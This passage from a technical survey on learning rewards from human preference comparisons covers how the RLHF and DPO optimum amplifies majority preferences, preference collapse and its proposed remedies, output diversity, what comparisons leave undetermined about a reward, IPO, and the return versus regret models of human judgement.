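A designer who could write the reward by hand could use the inverse formula to specify any policy with the right support. In RLHF, the difference between two rewards has to equal the log-odds of people's choices. If a share $p$ of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

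The target policy does not appear on the right-hand side. Once the reference model, $\beta$ and the raters are fixed, so is the ratio. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive an equivalent formula and note that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. The exponent is then between 10 and 100. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy gives $y_1$ with these probabilities:

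| People who prefer $y_1$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Suppose a designer wants A, B and C to appear 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, with the uniform reference model and $\beta=0.1$. A reward that produces this mixture exists, but it can be learned from people's choices only if they choose C over A 52.3% of the time. If they choose C over A 80% of the time, as in the running example, training will almost eliminate A and B.

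Raising $\beta$ to 1 removes the exponent but also gives the reference model much more influence relative to the reward. If the reference model gives $y_1$ 10% of the time and 80% of people prefer it, the optimal policy gives $y_1$ only 31% of the time. $\beta$ controls both how sharply training amplifies people's preferences and how closely the policy follows the reference model.

### Preference collapse

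*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which training virtually disregards minority preferences. In its motivating example, 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. Without a penalty, the optimal policy always gives the first answer.

The reward model in this example can be perfect. It correctly predicts that 51% of people will choose the first answer, so it gives that answer a slightly higher reward. The problem arises when training turns this small difference into a policy. Other researchers had blamed the skewed opinions of language models on using one reward for a diverse population, or on reward models that overfit limited data. Xiao and colleagues show that a bias would remain without either cause. Stopping training early reduces the effect, but the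 optimum that training moves towards is still biased.

They propose changing the objective so that the optimal policy matches the preferences in the reward model:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}}$$

For two answers, this gives each answer as often as people prefer it. To find a suitable objective, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an unknown function $R$ of each answer's probability and maximise $\sum_i\pi_i\,(r_i+R(\pi_i))$. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to every $\pi_i$ must be the same, so

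$$r_i+R(\pi_i)+\pi_iR'(\pi_i)=\text{constant}$$

If the policy matches the preferences, then $r_i=\log\pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this and differentiating once more gives

$$\pi R''(\pi)+2R'(\pi)+\frac{1}{\pi}=0$$

The solutions are $R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+C_2/\pi$, where the constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not affect the optimum. The average of $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability. Matching therefore requires an entropy bonus with a coefficient of exactly 1 and no reference model. In the running example, the optimal probabilities are again 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

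However, the reference model had also been keeping the text readable. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model, directly on the new objective, it failed to produce natural text. Its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, was 2,344, compared with 7.24 for ordinary RLHF. They suggest that the number of possible answers is too large. The problem arises even with a single token, which OPT-1.3B chooses from 50,272 options. Suppose one option is sensible and has a reward 10 points higher than each of the others. People would choose it over any one alternative more than 99.99% of the time, but its weight of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, is less than the combined weight of the alternatives. The matching policy would therefore produce a nonsensical token about 70% of the time.

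Xiao and colleagues therefore restricted the method to responses that resemble natural language. This lowered their measure of success, the divergence between the trained policy and the preferences in the reward model, from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for the larger Llama-2-7B. A substantial mismatch remained in both cases, and the divergence doesn't measure whether the reward model matches human preferences.

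Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but separate its influence from the entropy bonus. We can write the KL penalty as the difference between two terms:

$$-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)+\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

$H(\pi)$ is the entropy, and the other term is higher when the policy gives answers that are likely under the reference model. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy its own coefficient, $\alpha$. The optimal policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r/\alpha}$, so $\alpha$ controls how sharply training amplifies preferences. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and had it write 100 very short stories about a doctor. The DPO model often repeated the same doctor's name and family relationship. Their method with $\alpha=2\beta$ gave more variety. Sampling from the DPO model at a higher temperature,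 which flattens the probabilities of individual tokens, also increased variety but produced many non-words.

### Should a policy match people's preferences?

The case for matching is strongest when people reasonably disagree. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four answers receive 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. If each answer's weight $e^{r}$ is proportional to its support, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ with a uniform reference model gives the most popular answer more than 99.99% of the time, so a user could not tell from its answers that almost half the population disagreed.

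Variety can also help when a question has a correct answer but it is unclear which technique will find it. In another of their examples, 60% of preferred solutions to a geometry problem use one technique and 40% use another, and only the less popular one works. A policy that matches these proportions has a 99% chance of trying the working technique at least once in ten attempts. If we treat the proportions as preferences, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ uses that technique in only 1.7% of attempts, so its chance of trying it at least once in ten is about 16%.

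Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should know about a misconception held by half the population without repeating it in half its answers. Xiao and colleagues accept this and propose matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer. Raters disagree in 37% of cases in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of this may be random error caused by carelessness. When disagreement is random error, amplifying the majority works like taking a vote, which is usually more reliable than copying one randomly chosen rater. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the best results came from values of $\alpha$ between ordinary DPO and full matching.

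A 60% to 40% split could come from two groups with firm but different values, or from one group that makes many mistakes, and the proportions alone can't show which. The designer has to decide how sharply to amplify the split, and should probably decide differently for different kinds of prompt.

### Moving a proportion from 10% to 50%

Suppose a reference model writes 10% of its biographies about women, and the designer wants 50%. If the biographies are otherwise equally good, all those about women can have one reward and all those about men another. The odds of a biography being about a woman must rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 1, so the inverse formula gives the required reward gap:

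$$r(\text{woman})-r(\text{man})=\beta\ln 9$$

At $\beta=0.1$ the gap is 0.22, which corresponds to people preferring biographies about women 55.5% of the time. But people who judge one pair at a time have no reason to prefer either kind. If they are indifferent, the gap is zero and the trained model still writes 10% of its biographies about women, as the reference model does, even though nobody expressed a preference for that share.

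| People who prefer the biography of a woman | Share of biographies about women at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 52% | 20% |
| 55% | 45% |
| 55.5% | 50% |
| 60% | 87% |
| 65% | 98% |

Even if the designer could persuade people to choose at the required rate, the result would be hard to control. With 1,000 comparisons and an observed rate of 55.5%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so a policy fitted to such data could write from 23% to 78% of its biographies about women. The required rate also depends on $\beta$, and is 90% at $\beta=1$ and 50.5% at $\beta=0.01$.

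### Stating the proportion directly

Researchers had tried a more direct approach before RLHF became widespread. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, let the designer state the proportion itself. Let $\phi(y)$ be 1 if a text is about a woman and 0 otherwise. Their method looks for the distribution that has the required average of $\phi$ and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original model, as measured by KL divergence. The solution is

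$$p(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda\phi(y)}$$

The method calculates $\lambda$ by sampling from the original model and reweighting the samples until their average reaches the required value. In the example above, $\lambda=\ln 9$. The method then trains a network to imitate the resulting distribution.

This distribution is also the optimum of RLHF with the reward $\beta\lambda\phi(y)$. Korbak and colleagues say that a reward calculated for a single text cannot define such a constraint. They are right in that the reward doesn't specify 50%, since the same reward would produce 69% if the reference model started at 20%. But with $\lambda$ calculated for a particular reference model, an ordinary reward with a KL penalty can make the desired policy optimal.

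Khalifa and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a much smaller model than those in use today, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of its biographies were about women. With a target of 50%, the trained model reached about 36%. In another experiment, they set targets for four professions at once:

| Profession | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | about 20% |
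| Art | about 10% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

Khalifa and colleagues also asked for biographies only of scientists, half of them women. The share about scientists rose from 1.2% to 74.7%, and the share about women from 7.4% to 28.8%. All these changes went in the right direction, but the increases fell short of their targets. The mathematical solution can come as close to each target as the designer likes, and they say the main difficulty is training a network to reproduce it.

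In 17 other experiments, the researchers required every text to have some property, such as a particular word or a positive tone, and compared their method with earlier ones. One of these, the KL-penalised training from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, achieved slightly higher rewards but less variety. When they used it to train for a very positive tone, two texts accounted for 7,978 of 10,000 samples. The KL-penalised training was unstable in these experiments, so its optimum may have been more varied than the samples.

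### Very weak penalties and missing answers

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the answers with the highest reward. If several answers tie for the highest reward, it keeps them in the same proportions as the reference model. For example, if B and C tie and the reference model gives C twice as often as B, the policy approaches one third B and two thirds C. When $\beta$ is exactly zero, every division between B and C is equally good, so the objective no longer determines the policy.

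Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty protects variety or destroys it. Slocum and colleagues blame it for the loss of variety, while *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that it prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model can give keeps a positive probability. Both claims fit the formula. At $\beta=0.1$, answer A in the running example keeps a probability of about one in a million, which is positive but too small for a user to distinguish from zero.

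A stronger penalty preserves more variety but can limit what the model learns. In a theoretical analysis of planning tasks, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that, without the penalty, variety keeps falling during training. With the penalty, the model keeps some of its original variety but is less accurate on the training tasks. If the original model is weak, staying close to it can also prevent useful learning.

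No reward can introduce an answer that the reference model never gives. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)=0$, then $\pi^*(y)=0$ for any finite reward and any $\beta$ above zero, because giving the answer any probability would make the divergence infinite. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes the corresponding problem for DPO, whose formula for the reward divides by this zero. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) makes the same point about OAPL, a recent training method with a target of this form. OAPL can preserve or reweight the kinds of behaviour already in its reference model, but it cannot add new ones.

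Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice rare answers matter more than impossible ones. Suppose the reference model gives a certain kind of answer once in a million attempts, and 80% of people prefer it to the usual kind. At $\beta=0.1$ this preference multiplies its odds by about a million, so the optimal policy gives it roughly half the time. Yet 100,000 training samples drawn from the reference model have only about a 10% chance of including the answer even once, so training will probably never find it.

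### Lost variety in trained models

Trained models can lack variety for at least three reasons. The optimal policy may be narrow, as in preference collapse. The data may be too limited to estimate that policy accurately. Or the training algorithm may produce a narrow policy even though the objective does not require one.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) centers on the difference between an estimation error and a narrow optimum. It measures variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. The collision probability is 0.43 for the policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. For the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$, it is 0.998, or 2.3 times as high. This gap involves no estimation error, so collecting more comparisons would not reduce it.

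Estimation errors from limited data can make a model's output either too narrow or too varied. Skobelev and colleagues study supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns directly from examples of the target distribution. They prove that the model's collision probability differs from the target's by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, so the difference disappears as the model learns the target. They then fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the human answers. With enough human data, the ratio for all four came close to 1. On programming problems, some models started above the human level and others below it, and they moved towards it with fine-tuning. These experiments suggest that narrow output is not an inherent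 limitation of language models. They do not show that more comparisons would fix RLHF, because its optimum can differ from the human distribution.

The training algorithm can narrow the policy even when the objective allows variety. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study training that maximises the expected reward with no KL penalty. They show that the probabilities of outcomes $i$ and $j$ change according to

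$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the policy's current average reward. Suppose two outcomes tie for the highest reward and a third is worse. The tied outcomes have the same positive $a$, so whichever is already more common gains on the other. Nothing in the objective favours it, since every division between the two is optimal. Sinha and colleagues say that collapse is inevitable even when all rewards are equal. In that case, however, $a_i$ is zero for every outcome and their own equation predicts no change, so any drift must come from sampling noise.

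They demonstrated the effect on a grid with four equally good regions. A policy trained with GRPO, a widely used algorithm, put most of its probability on one region, but it covered all four when each reward was divided by the current probability of its outcome. In theory, this correction produces each outcome in proportion to its reward. That makes it a poor fit for rewards learned from comparisons, because adding a constant to every reward changes the proportions but none of the predicted choices. In the running example, the correction would produce A, B and C 0%, 33% and 67% of the time, but adding 1 to every reward would change this to 20%, 33% and 47%.

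The evidence from RLHF itself is mixed. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary of earlier work, one experiment found that RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. Another found that some model families lose most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on comparisons, while others lose it during DPO. The literature review in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) adds other possible causes, including the template for formatting conversations and the way DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers. It also cites evidence that models trained on preferences retain more variety if one counts only high-quality answers.

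People's judgements may add to the loss. Skobelev and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which raters tended to favour text that the original model already found likely, even when the answers were equally correct. A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. If people in the biography example choose biographies of men, the more common kind, 52.7% of the time, then at $\beta=0.1$ the share of biographies about women falls from 10% to under 4%.

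## What comparisons leave undetermined about the reward

Training can produce the target policy only if some reward expresses that policy and the comparisons lead to that reward or another that works equally well. Sometimes a suitable reward exists but the comparisons don't single it out. For example, a slow delivery by the cup-carrying robot could have a utility of 0.9 or 0.99. Both values fit the same ranking of outcomes, but if hurrying breaks one cup in twenty, it is optimal only under the first value.

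### Changes to the reward that comparisons cannot detect

A quantity is partially identifiable if unlimited data would narrow it down to a set of values but not to a single one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out these sets for step rewards in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* by asking which changes to a reward would leave all the data the same. A change of this kind is harmless for a given purpose, such as finding an optimal policy, if it never alters the result.

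One of these changes is potential shaping. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, which is zero once the run has ended, and replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a full run, the added terms cancel except for the number at the start. Suppose a hospital robot starts in a lift and rewards are not discounted. Button 1 takes the robot to the ward and button 2 to the pharmacy, and the run ends when it delivers its load.

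| | Press 1 | Press 2 | Deliver to ward | Deliver to pharmacy | Total for ward run | Total for pharmacy run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward P | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Reward Q | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Setting $\Phi$ to 4 in the ward and 0 elsewhere turns P into Q. Each full run has the same total reward under P as under Q, so comparisons of full runs cannot show whether people value the delivery to the ward or the pressing of button 1.

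Three other changes matter for comparisons:

- Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Masking changes the rewards for transitions that never occur.
- A zero-preserving monotonic change keeps the order of the rewards, and keeps zero at zero, but can stretch or shrink the gaps between them.

What comparisons leave undetermined about the reward depends on what people compare and whether they make errors. In this table, "with errors" means that people choose with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula.

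| What people compare | Undetectable changes | Is the optimal policy safe? |
|---|---|---|
| clips of any length, with errors | masking of impossible transitions | yes |
| full runs, with errors | shaping, masking of unreachable transitions | yes |
| clips of any length, without errors | scaling, masking, in some environments any zero-preserving monotonic change | not always |
| full runs, without errors | scaling, shaping, masking, sometimes more | not always |
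| lotteries over full runs, without errors | scaling, shaping, masking | yes |

For full runs and lotteries, $\Phi$ must be the same in every start state. The shaping then adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it preserves their ordering. Scaling the reward also preserves the ordering if there is no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving $\beta$.

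Clip comparisons in which people sometimes choose wrongly determine the most about the reward, because they include comparisons between a single step and an empty clip. The empty clip has a total reward of zero, so the log-odds of choosing the step over it equal the step's reward. It is hard to imagine asking a person to make that comparison. If all clips have the same length, as is more usual, adding a constant to the reward for every step also has no effect on the comparisons. Such a constant can change the optimal policy where runs can end early, because a positive constant favours longer runs and a negative one shorter runs. Skalse and colleagues leave limits on clip length to future work.

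If people compare clips without error, how much their comparisons determine about the reward depends on the environment. Suppose there is one state, where action $a$ earns 1 and action $b$ earns $1+\gamma$, with $\gamma$ the discount factor. People are then indifferent between doing $b$ once and doing $a$ twice, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. Most environments have fewer such ties.

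Letting people give more detailed answers to comparisons can introduce new ambiguities. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people call two trajectories incomparable, and treat that answer as a sign that objectives conflict. In their model, sufficiently varied comparisons determine the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, the comparisons cannot show which is which, and with three or more, infinitely many sets of separate rewards fit the comparisons equally well.

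### Scores for different prompts

For a language model, each prompt is a different start state, and people compare two answers to the same prompt. The constant that cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula can therefore differ between prompts, and we can write it as $b(x)$ for prompt $x$. It is harmless within a prompt, and also when training averages over prompts, because the policy has no influence on which prompts arrive. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if

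$$r_1(x,y)=a\,r_2(x,y)+b(x),\qquad a>0$$

The constants matter when scores are compared across prompts. If a poem scores 2.1 and a computer program scores 5.3, the poem may still be better. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) states that scores are determined only if a chain of comparisons links all the items and a convention fixes the remaining constant. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) points out that if people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing the two. A reward network still scores both, but the gap between the scores depends on how the network generalises. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends evaluating a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute utility.

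A developer who discards every answer that scores below 3 could therefore throw away good poems and keep bad programs. An agent that chooses its own tasks has the same problem, because its choice depends on $b(x)$.

The constants can be chosen freely for each prompt, but the multiplier $a$ has to be the same for all prompts. This matters when improving some answers makes others worse. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, worth 100, and another makes two small improvements in style, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, but the first is far better overall.

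Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the best available model from comparisons that record only which answer is better. If two models are each better than the other on one prompt, two designers can agree on which answer is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They supply identical data, so the algorithm must choose the same model for both, and one designer gets the wrong model. Training does seem to make such trade-offs. In one DPO run, the loss on 27% of validation prompts ended up higher than at the start.

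### Rankings without errors do not fix attitudes to risk

Even for a single prompt or task, a ranking does not determine how much better one output is than another. Outputs A, B and C could have utilities of 0, 1.5 and 2, or of 0, 0.5 and 2, and the ranking would be C first, B second and A last in both cases. Suppose the system can either produce B for certain or take a gamble that produces A or C with equal probability. The gamble has an average utility of 1 under both sets of utilities, so B is the better choice under the first set and the gamble is better under the second.

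If the system could simply choose C, the disagreement about B would not affect the optimal policy. The disagreement matters when outcomes are uncertain or there is a KL penalty. With $\beta=1$ and a reference model that gives the three answers equally often, the optimal policy gives B 35% of the time under the first set of utilities and 16% under the second.

Asking people to compare B with such gambles, as in Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's break-even method, would settle the question. Standard RLHF instead infers the gaps from how often people disagree.

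| Choice | Utilities 0, 1.5, 2 | Utilities 0, 0.5, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 82% | 62% |
| C over B | 62% | 82% |
| C over A | 88% | 88% |

With enough choices of this kind, the two sets of utilities are easy to tell apart. If people stopped making errors, all six percentages would be 100% and the choices would no longer distinguish the two sets. Noisy comparisons can determine more about a reward than perfect ones, but only if the noise has the assumed form. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on this assumption.

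### Does disagreement measure strength of preference?

Estimating how often people prefer one answer to another requires many comparisons of the same pair, but most datasets contain only one per pair. A network can still learn something about the strength of a preference from similar pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known utilities, and the utility gaps predicted by a network trained with the Bradley-Terry formula correlated with the true gaps. Their own method also ranks comparisons by another sign of strength, such as how quickly a person answered, and it matched the ordinary network's results with 61% to 83% of the data. Because some people answer more slowly than others, the method ranks response times only within groups, such as one person's answers. The response times were simulated, so the experiment does not show how well real ones would work.

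Even with unlimited verdicts on every pair, the formula needs people to be equally sensitive to reward differences in every comparison. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) drops this assumption and writes the log-odds of choosing answer $i$ over answer $j$ as

$$\ell_{ij}=\eta_{ij}+w_{ij}\,(v_i-v_j)$$

where $v$ is the reward, $w_{ij}$ is how much attention people pay to the difference and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default, a pull towards one answer regardless of its reward. Suppose people choose $i$ twice as often as $j$, so the log-odds are 0.69. Three explanations fit equally well:

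| Reward difference | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 1 | 0 |
| 6.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.69 |

In the last row, people usually choose the answer with the lower reward. The paper proves that any set of rewards can fit any choice rates in this way. Without defaults, the choice rates determine the order of the rewards but not the gaps between them. More data or a larger network cannot help, because every explanation makes the same predictions.

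*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) finds a similar problem when each answer has its own noise level, and addresses it by adding questions about single answers. If an answer's perceived value is normally distributed, two fixed thresholds are enough to determine its average and standard deviation. For example, if the value exceeds 0 in 84% of judgements and 1 in 50% of them, its average and standard deviation must both be 1.

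The inferred reward also depends on the assumed distribution of the noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry formula follows from a more general model of random scores only under particular assumptions about their distribution. If the noise in the difference between two answers is normal, a 99.99% preference implies a reward gap 15 times as large as a 60% preference does. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it is 23 times as large. The two give similar results for choice rates near 50%, so the assumption matters most for strong preferences.

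Whitfill and Slocum tried to check these assumptions by asking five people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected over 25,000 of these judgements, which each took roughly 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. The amounts were more concentrated around the centre than the formula implies, with fewer extreme values. This is fairly weak evidence, because the formula describes repeated judgements of one pair and the researchers pooled many different pairs. They also found that a model trained on the payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. This is stronger evidence, although some of the gap may arise because training on choices does not put a model's rewards in units of money.

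The weakest assumption is that people agree more often when more is at stake. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one. Nearly everyone will also prefer accurate health information to dangerous advice. The choice rates are the same, so the formula gives both improvements the same value. They show how easy it is to see which answer is better, which may have little to do with how much it matters. (Identical choice rates can also come from groups of people with very different strengths of preference, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes.)

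In another experiment, Whitfill and Slocum tested whether this leads training to the wrong model. They built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could say which model they preferred overall. DPO using ordinary choices favoured the preferred model in 83% of 401 cases, and a version using the payments did so in 90%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where DPO was right 33% of the time and the payment version 92%. Ordinary choices were usually good enough, but they did badly when strength of preference made a difference.

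A full chatbot trained on the payments gave the preferred answer about as often as one trained with DPO, 51.6% against 51.1%. When answers were weighted by how much people would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The DPO chatbot did better on style. The payments were hypothetical, so it is unclear how closely they match what people would actually pay.

### Unanimous choices

If everyone prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, the Bradley-Terry formula has no finite solution, because it requires $\sigma(d)=1$, and $\sigma(d)$ only approaches 1 as the reward gap $d$ grows without limit. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimal policy then never produces $y_2$, however strong the KL penalty and however often the reference model produces it. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$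 by $e^{d/\beta}$, which is infinite for any penalty strength $\beta$.

This can happen even when people disagree, because the recorded choices can be unanimous by chance. If 80% of people prefer $y_1$, all five of five verdicts will favour it 33% of the time. With only one verdict per pair, the recorded rate is always 0% or 100%.

In practice, separate reward models tend to avoid the problem because developers limit how closely the models fit the data. Azar and colleagues think this makes standard RLHF more robust than DPO, which has no separate reward model. But the size of the reward gap then depends on choices such as when to stop training, so it is a poor measure of how strongly people prefer one answer to the other.

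Their remedy starts from a more general objective. The policy produces an answer $y$, a fixed distribution $\mu$ produces a rival $y'$, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Setting $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ gives the same optimum as RLHF and DPO if the Bradley-Terry model holds. This function has no upper limit, and raising a choice rate from 99% to 99.9% increases it by about as much as raising the rate from 50% to 91%. Azar and colleagues replace it with $\Psi(q)=q$ and call the method identity preference optimisation (IPO). The reward for an answer is then its average win rate against $\mu$, which cannot exceed 1.

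Take two answers that the reference model and $\mu$ both give equally often. Their win rates differ by $p-\tfrac12$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer $y_1$, so the optimal policy gives $y_1$ with probability $\sigma\big((p-\tfrac12)/\beta\big)$:

| Penalty strength | RLHF or DPO, 80% prefer $y_1$ | RLHF or DPO, all prefer $y_1$ | IPO, 80% prefer $y_1$ | IPO, all prefer $y_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
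| $\beta=10$ | 53.5% | 100% | 50.7% | 51.2% |
| $\beta=1$ | 80% | 100% | 57.4% | 62.2% |
| $\beta=0.1$ | over 99.99% | 100% | 95.3% | 99.3% |

IPO doesn't need to estimate the win rates separately. For each comparison, it pushes the log-odds of the preferred answer, relative to the reference model, towards $1/(2\beta)$. IPO's loss rises again once the log-odds pass that value, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as they increase.

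This restores the effect of the KL penalty but does not recover how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Fixing a spelling mistake and removing dangerous advice still count equally if everyone prefers both changes. An answer's win rate also depends on the answers it is compared with, so changing $\mu$ can change the optimal policy even if nobody's preferences have changed.

### When the environment changes

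The hospital robot's two rewards, P and Q, agree on every full run and both make pressing button 1 optimal. Suppose an electrician then rewires the lift so that button 1 leads to the pharmacy and button 2 to the ward.

| | Total for pressing 1 | Total for pressing 2 | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward P | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 | button 2, to the ward |
| Reward Q | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 0 = 0 | button 1, to the pharmacy |

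Both rewards fitted all the original comparisons exactly, but only P still sends the robot to the ward. The rooms and buttons are the same as before, and only where the buttons lead has changed.

In this example, rewards depend on the state and action, as in the network that Christiano and colleagues trained. If a reward can also depend on the next state, the original comparisons do not constrain the reward for pressing button 1 and arriving at the pharmacy, because that transition could not occur before the rewiring. The reward the network learns for it then depends entirely on how the network generalises.

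A change in probabilities alone is less of a problem. Suppose a new floor raises the delivery robot's chance of breaking a cup from 0.5% to 5%. People have already compared runs with and without broken cups, so if their choice rates revealed the right utilities, those utilities still apply. Error-free rankings, however, can leave it unclear whether a slow delivery is worth 0.9 or 0.99. With a 0.5% chance of breakage, hurrying is optimal at either value. At 5%, the optimal policy depends on which value is right.

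Demonstrations can leave the reward even less determined than comparisons do. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an expert's behaviour is the only evidence and rewards may depend on the next state, the average reward for an action in a new environment can take any value wherever the transition probabilities have changed.

They suggest collecting data from several environments. For the hospital robot, a few comparisons made after the rewiring would be enough to distinguish P from Q, because people would still prefer the run that ends in the ward, which P predicts and Q does not.

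## What people judge when they compare two behaviours

Any reward learned from comparisons depends on an assumption about what people were judging. The usual assumption is that they add up the reward from each behaviour and tend to choose the behaviour with the larger total. If they were judging something else, such as whether the actions were sensible, the same choices imply a different reward.

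### Return and regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the usual assumption the partial-return model. They propose an alternative, the regret model, in which people compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Both models put a score $g$ for each clip into the Bradley-Terry formula, but they define it differently. Without discounting, and when actions have predictable effects, the definitions are

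$$g_{\text{return}}=\sum_t r_t,\qquad g_{\text{regret}}=-\text{regret}=\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})-V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return available from state $s$. The regret model therefore takes into account where the clip starts and where it leaves the agent.

Suppose a robot in a corridor loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. From a distance of $d$ steps, the best it can do is $V^*=-d$. Two clips both start five steps from the goal and last two steps:

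| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the end | 3 | 7 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| $V^*$ at the end minus $V^*$ at the start | −3 + 5 = 2 | −7 + 5 = −2 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The regret model predicts that 98% will choose the one heading towards the goal, which seems much closer to what most people would do.

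When chance affects the outcome, the regret of a step is $V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. Luck makes no difference to regret. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1 in 200 chance of paying 100. A clip of someone buying the winning ticket has a return of 99, but its regret is 0.5, the same as a losing ticket's. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, and that instructions can influence which they judge.

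The two models make the same prediction if actions have predictable effects and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task. The starting values then cancel and the final values are zero. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions when no further conversation follows. The predictions can differ for short clips of a robot or for replies in the middle of a conversation.

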